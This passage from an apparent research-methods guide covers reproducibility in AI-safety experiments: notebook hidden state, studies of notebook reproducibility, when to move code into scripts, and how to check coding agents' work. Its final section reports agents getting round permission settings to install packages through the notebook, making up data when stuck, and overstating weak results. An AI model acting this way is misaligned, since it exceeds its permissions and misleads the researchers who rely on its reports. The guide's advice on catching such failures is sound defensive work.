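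Companies also withdraw models from their servers. If the researcher has cached every reply, she can still rerun her analysis and get the same numbers, but she can't ask the old model new questions. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Should Psychologists Use AI and Big Data?* describes a guide that makes open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, the default for reproducibility. She could follow that advice for the model she fine-tunes, but if she is studying how a company's closed model behaves, the best she can do is save every reply with its date and the exact name of the model version.

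A script can also repeat a mistake on every run. The commenter warns that some datasets come unshuffled, so the first *n* items are not a random sample. Suppose her test file holds 1,000 requests with all the harmful ones first, and `train.py` takes the first 200. Every test request is then harmful. The model she trained only on refusals gets an excellent score, and she never sees it turn down the harmless requests further down the file. All three seeds give the same result, and so would a rerun a year later. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". She would have to read the test requests to find this mistake.

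## How do notebooks mislead, and when should code leave them?

Suppose the researcher also wants to know how harmful her model's replies are. She has a larger model score 100 responses from 0 to 10, and counts a response as harmful if its score is above a threshold. Forty responses score above 5, and 15 score above 7. Her notebook has four cells:

```python
#%% load the scores
scores = read_scores("scores.jsonl")

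#%% choose the threshold
threshold = 5

#%% label the responses
harmful = [s > threshold for s in scores]

#%% plot the share of harmful responses
plt.bar(["harmful"], [100 * sum(harmful) / len(harmful)])
plt.title(f"threshold {threshold}")
```

She runs all four and gets a bar at 40% under the title "threshold 5". After reading some responses, she decides that 5 catches too many mild ones. She changes the threshold to 7 and reruns that cell and the plot cell. The title now reads "threshold 7", but the bar is still at 40% when it should be at 15%. She forgot to rerun the labelling cell, so `harmful` still holds the labels from threshold 5.

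Programmers call this hidden state. The kernel's memory holds values that the visible code would no longer produce if she ran it from the top. Python reports no error because every line is valid, and the mistake is easy to miss because 40% is believable. If she restarts the kernel and runs every cell, the bar drops to 15%.

Jupyter does leave a clue by numbering cells in the order she ran them. Hers now read 1, 5, 3 and 6 from top to bottom, which shows that she hasn't made new labels since changing the threshold. The blog post *restart and run all or it didn't happen* (2023) accepts a notebook only if every cell has run and the numbers increase down the page.

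A notebook's results can be wrong even when its execution numbers increase from top to bottom. Suppose the scoring model used 10 for harmless and 0 for harmful, and she added a second cell, `scores = [10 - s for s in scores]`, to flip the scale. If she accidentally runs that cell twice, the scores flip back. If she then runs the rest in order, the cells are numbered 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the missing 2 is the only sign of the problem.

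A script can't make these mistakes through leftover variables, since each run starts with none in memory. But if it saved the labels to a file and reused them without checking the threshold, it would draw the same wrong bar.

### Grus's criticism and the remedies

Joel Grus's first complaint in *I don't like notebooks* (2018), a talk to a conference of Jupyter users, was hidden state. He had just helped yet another newcomer who found Python bewildering because running cells out of order had created hidden state. According to a summary on the blog Revolutions (2018), he also argued that notebooks encourage bad habits and discourage people from testing their code or dividing it into modules.

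Users of notebooks have several remedies, which fix different faults:

| Remedy | What it fixes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the kernel and run every cell | Old values in memory, including functions whose cells she has deleted | She may forget to do it, and she has to wait for the slow cells again |
| `#%%` files | Files that are hard to compare between versions or reuse in other code | The kernel can still hold old values |
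| nbstripout | Saved outputs that swell the version history | The kernel can still hold old values, and colleagues lose the saved results they could have compared with their own |
| Notebooks that rerun dependent cells | Cells that she forgot to rerun after a change | A small edit can set off a slow cell, and some changes go undetected |

marimo, a notebook for Python, takes the last approach. It reads the code to find out which variables each cell defines and uses. When she changes the threshold to 7, marimo reruns the labelling cell and then the plot, but doesn't reload the scores. It also refuses to let two cells define the same variable, so she would have to give the flipped scores a new name. Running `flipped = [10 - s for s in scores]` twice does no harm.

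The idea is older than marimo. In a note on Grus's talk, Simon Willison praised Observable, whose cells update each other like those in a spreadsheet, for solving the problem of running cells out of order. In *The Future of Notebooks*, Crichton (2018) described leaving the same conference convinced that notebooks of this kind were the future.

Notebooks that rerun cells automatically, such as marimo, work best when the cells take little time or money to run. If a cell generates 200 replies, the researcher may not want it to run each time she edits the instruction above it. marimo can instead mark such cells as out of date and wait for her to run them. It doesn't detect when one cell changes the contents of a list that another cell created, so it's still worth doing a full restart before trusting a result.

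### Do public notebooks run again?

Pimentel, Murta and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks*, examined 1.4 million notebooks from GitHub, guided by criticisms like Grus's. They tried to run 863,878 of them, all in Python, for up to five minutes each. Missing or broken packages stopped 29%, undefined names stopped 15%, and missing files stopped 13%.

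An undefined name can indicate hidden state, because the author may have deleted a cell whose variable stayed in memory. But Pimentel and colleagues ran the cells in the order of their saved numbers and skipped any without one, so their method may have caused some of these errors. Among notebooks with a clear order, 36% had cells out of order and 77% had gaps in the numbering. When the team later tried other cell orders, the share that reproduced rose from 4.9% to 15%, according to *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025), so some notebooks had failed only because their recorded cell order was wrong.

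Many of these notebooks were probably never meant to last, since about 22% contained words such as "homework" or "course". Samuel and Mietchen (2023), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, looked only at notebooks that accompany research papers. They reran 10,388 after installing the listed packages. Package errors still stopped about 63% of them, while undefined names stopped under 4%.

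Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues (2026), in *Containing the Reproducibility Gap*, ran 443 notebooks from the same collection in containers, which are isolated environments with their own software. Their program also guessed unlisted packages from the code. This solved the installation problems in 64 of 96 repositories, but most notebooks then hit another error, such as a missing data file. The team also found 114 notebooks whose output can change from run to run, for example because the code uses random numbers or the current time. Those notebooks may fail to match an earlier run even if nothing is wrong with them.

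Nguyen, Gill and Gulzar (2025), in *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?*, studied notebooks from GitHub projects that at least four users had starred. Missing modules stopped 55% of the notebooks from running, while undefined names stopped only 0.9%. Kashiwa, Kurdak and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality*, ran 19 notebooks from 2024 *Nature* papers by hand and spent up to an hour trying to fix errors in each. Eleven failed because data files were missing.

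*A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (2021) allows a comparison between these results and those for scripts. Trisovic, Lau and colleagues ran R code that researchers had deposited with their data on Harvard Dataverse. Nearly all of it was script code, since only about 3% of the deposits contained R Markdown, a format that mixes code and text.

| Study | Sample | Ran without errors | Gave the same results |
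|---|---|---|---|
| Pimentel and colleagues | 863,878 notebooks on GitHub | 24.1% | 4.0% |
| Samuel and Mietchen | 10,388 notebooks from biomedical papers | 11.6% | 8.5% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 42,546 popular notebooks on GitHub | 18.5% | Not compared |
| Samuel and colleagues | 443 notebooks from biomedical papers, in containers | 13.3% | 3.4% |
| Kashiwa and colleagues | 19 notebooks from *Nature* papers, by hand | 2 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
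| Trisovic and colleagues | 3,830 R files that finished or crashed within the time limit | 25% | Checked for only three deposits |

The R scripts ran successfully about as often as the notebooks in the largest study. After a program corrected file paths and installed missing libraries, the share of scripts that ran rose to 40%.

### Why these figures can't separate notebooks from scripts

The samples differ in much more than format. The R files came mostly from social scientists who deposited code for others to use, while the GitHub notebooks included homework. Trisovic and colleagues found the highest success rates at journals with the strictest rules on sharing code and data, so what people do before they publish may matter more than the type of file.

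The studies also count failures differently. About half the R files ran out of time, and the 25% success rate excludes them. Counting them all as failures would lower it to 12%. Samuel and Mietchen excluded notebooks whose packages wouldn't install, and including those would lower their success rate from 11.6% to 7.6%.

Most of the failures have little to do with notebooks, since a missing package or data file would also stop a script. Such an error can keep hidden state from being detected, because people usually import packages near the top and these studies mostly recorded only the error that stopped the notebook. If the researcher's notebook fails in its first cell, nobody finds out that her labels were stale. The share of notebooks with undefined names, 0.9%, therefore probably underestimates the share with hidden state.

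In *Why do Machine Learning Notebooks Crash?*, Wang, Meijer and colleagues (2024) studied error messages saved in notebooks. These show what went wrong while people were working, whereas the other studies reran notebooks later on different machines. In a sample of 746 crashes, 19.4% came from problems specific to notebooks, mostly from running cells out of order. This figure doesn't measure how often notebooks crash, or how often they give a wrong answer without crashing, as the threshold chart did.

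The evidence on Grus's other complaints is mixed. Only 1.5% of the notebooks that Pimentel and colleagues checked imported a testing tool, but Trisovic and colleagues found no testing libraries in the R code. About 54% of the notebooks defined functions, compared with 33% of the R files. Researchers seem to skip testing and writing functions in scripts too, though R users may have less need to write functions.

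Kashiwa and colleagues compared notebooks with Python scripts. Notebook code changed existing variables more often, and the changes to any one variable were more spread out. This makes hidden state more likely, since a reader has to track distant cells to know what a variable holds. The comparison doesn't prove that notebooks cause this, because people may choose notebooks for messier work.

### Signs that code should move

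A researcher has good reason to move her code into scripts when a rerun would be expensive, several people work on the code, she keeps reusing the same cells in new experiments, or others will rely on the result. If restructuring cuts the chance of a bug by *p*, and a rerun would take *R* hours, she saves an expected *pR* hours of reruns.

Suppose the work takes six hours and cuts the chance of a bug by 10 percentage points. If a rerun takes 80 hours, she saves an expected 8 hours and comes out 2 hours ahead. If it takes 2 hours, she saves an expected 12 minutes and loses nearly six hours overall. She breaks even when a rerun takes 60 hours.

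Her 24-run sweep takes 16 GPU-hours, so on this count she should leave the code as it is. If she plans to repeat the sweep on a dozen models, a bug could waste 192 GPU-hours, and the expected saving rises to about 19. An hour of GPU time isn't worth an hour of her own, especially if the GPUs run overnight, so she would have to decide how much the delay and the money matter to her. The 10 points are also a guess, since none of these studies measured how many bugs restructuring prevents.

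The calculation assumes that she finds the bug. If she doesn't, she won't rerun the experiment, but she may publish a wrong number, and other researchers may build on it. Careful code can therefore be worth writing for a result that will go into a paper, even if the experiment takes only two hours.

It is easy to see why rewriting often reveals bugs from running cells out of order, as Hughes and Perez found. Suppose she moves the labelling code into a function in a separate file:

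```python
def share_harmful(scores, threshold):
    return sum(s > threshold for s in scores) / len(scores)
```

The function can't access the kernel's variables, so she has to pass it the scores and the threshold each time. It makes new labels on every call, so it can't reuse old ones. If the code needs another variable that she forgot to pass, Python stops with an error. She can also check the function against the notebook code by running both on the same saved scores. If the notebook gives 40% and the function gives 15%, either the notebook code had a bug or she introduced one in the function.

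Code review catches other mistakes, such as a threshold that wrongly excludes scores of exactly 7. Hughes and Perez report that they found many bugs in their projects once they had colleagues review the core code. They recommend small changes, because people check less thoroughly when a change touches many files. They also ask teams to make reviewing a top priority so that everyone soon has the corrected code. They don't say how many bugs they found or how long the reviews took.

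### Building too much too early

A researcher can also restructure too soon. If she spends six hours building a codebase for each of five ideas and only one works, 24 of the 30 hours go into ideas she drops. She may also design the code badly, because she doesn't yet know which settings she will want to change. A framework for comparing ten models, for example, is little use if the interesting result depends on the wording of one prompt.

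Hughes and Perez warn against over-engineering both early experiments that need little compute and projects that one person manages. The longest comment on their post recommends running simple, fast experiments on simple infrastructure before expensive ones on complex infrastructure. For projects that involve fine-tuning, the commenter often starts with a model of about a billion parameters, one GPU and a basic training loop. This can give a first indication in a few minutes, and it makes the commenter consider mundane explanations for a surprising result.

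She could move the code gradually, putting the function that labels responses into a shared file as soon as two notebooks need it and leaving the plots where they are. If a coding agent does the restructuring and she spends one hour checking for bugs it may have added, the break-even point drops from a 60-hour rerun to a 10-hour one.

### Checking an agent's experiment

An agent working in a notebook can leave hidden state behind just as a person can, so the researcher should restart the kernel and run every cell before accepting the agent's result. Goodfire also saw that when permission settings stopped agents from installing packages through the terminal, some found a way to do it through the notebook. This is a security problem, and it can leave the notebook dependent on packages nobody has listed.

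A clean restart won't catch made-up data, though. Goodfire found that agents sometimes made up data when they couldn't fix a bug. In one example, an agent that couldn't download a dataset justified drawing the trend it expected. A script that does this will run from top to bottom and give the same false result every time.

Agents also read their results too favourably. Goodfire describes write-ups that stress the one input in 100 that worked, and an agent that called an F1 score of 0.5 "meaningful signal". F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. If half the cases are positive, answering "yes" every time scores 0.67, so a classifier that scores 0.5 may do worse than one that ignores its input. Other agents mistook obvious bugs for breakthroughs and accepted 100% accuracy at face value.

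Goodfire has a second agent review finished experiments, or watch the first agent as it works and step in when it takes shortcuts. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. Those were 2025 models, and Goodfire expected many of the problems with agents' work to fade as models improved. It did not report how often the reviewing agents missed problems.

Nanda advises researchers to re-implement key results by hand. If an agent reports that a false claim of authority cuts refusals from 30% to 5%, the researcher could open the saved replies, read a few dozen, and write her own ten lines of code to count the refusals. She would then see whether the replies were invented or the agent had counted empty ones as compliance.

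The July 2026 post about letting agents run whole experiments takes a lighter approach. Its author briefly checks each experiment for major mistakes and, if the experiment is complicated, asks the agent for a single file that reproduces the main result. A person can read that file from top to bottom, run it, and see whether roughly the same effect appears. The author checks a result fully only once other work depends on it, because in exploratory research, moving on to the next experiment often matters more.

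This saves a lot of reviewing, but an agent that misunderstood the experiment may repeat the mistake in the short version. If it wrongly treated a high score as harmless, both programs would produce the same wrong result. A researcher who writes the key step herself, starting from the raw responses, has a better chance of noticing the error.
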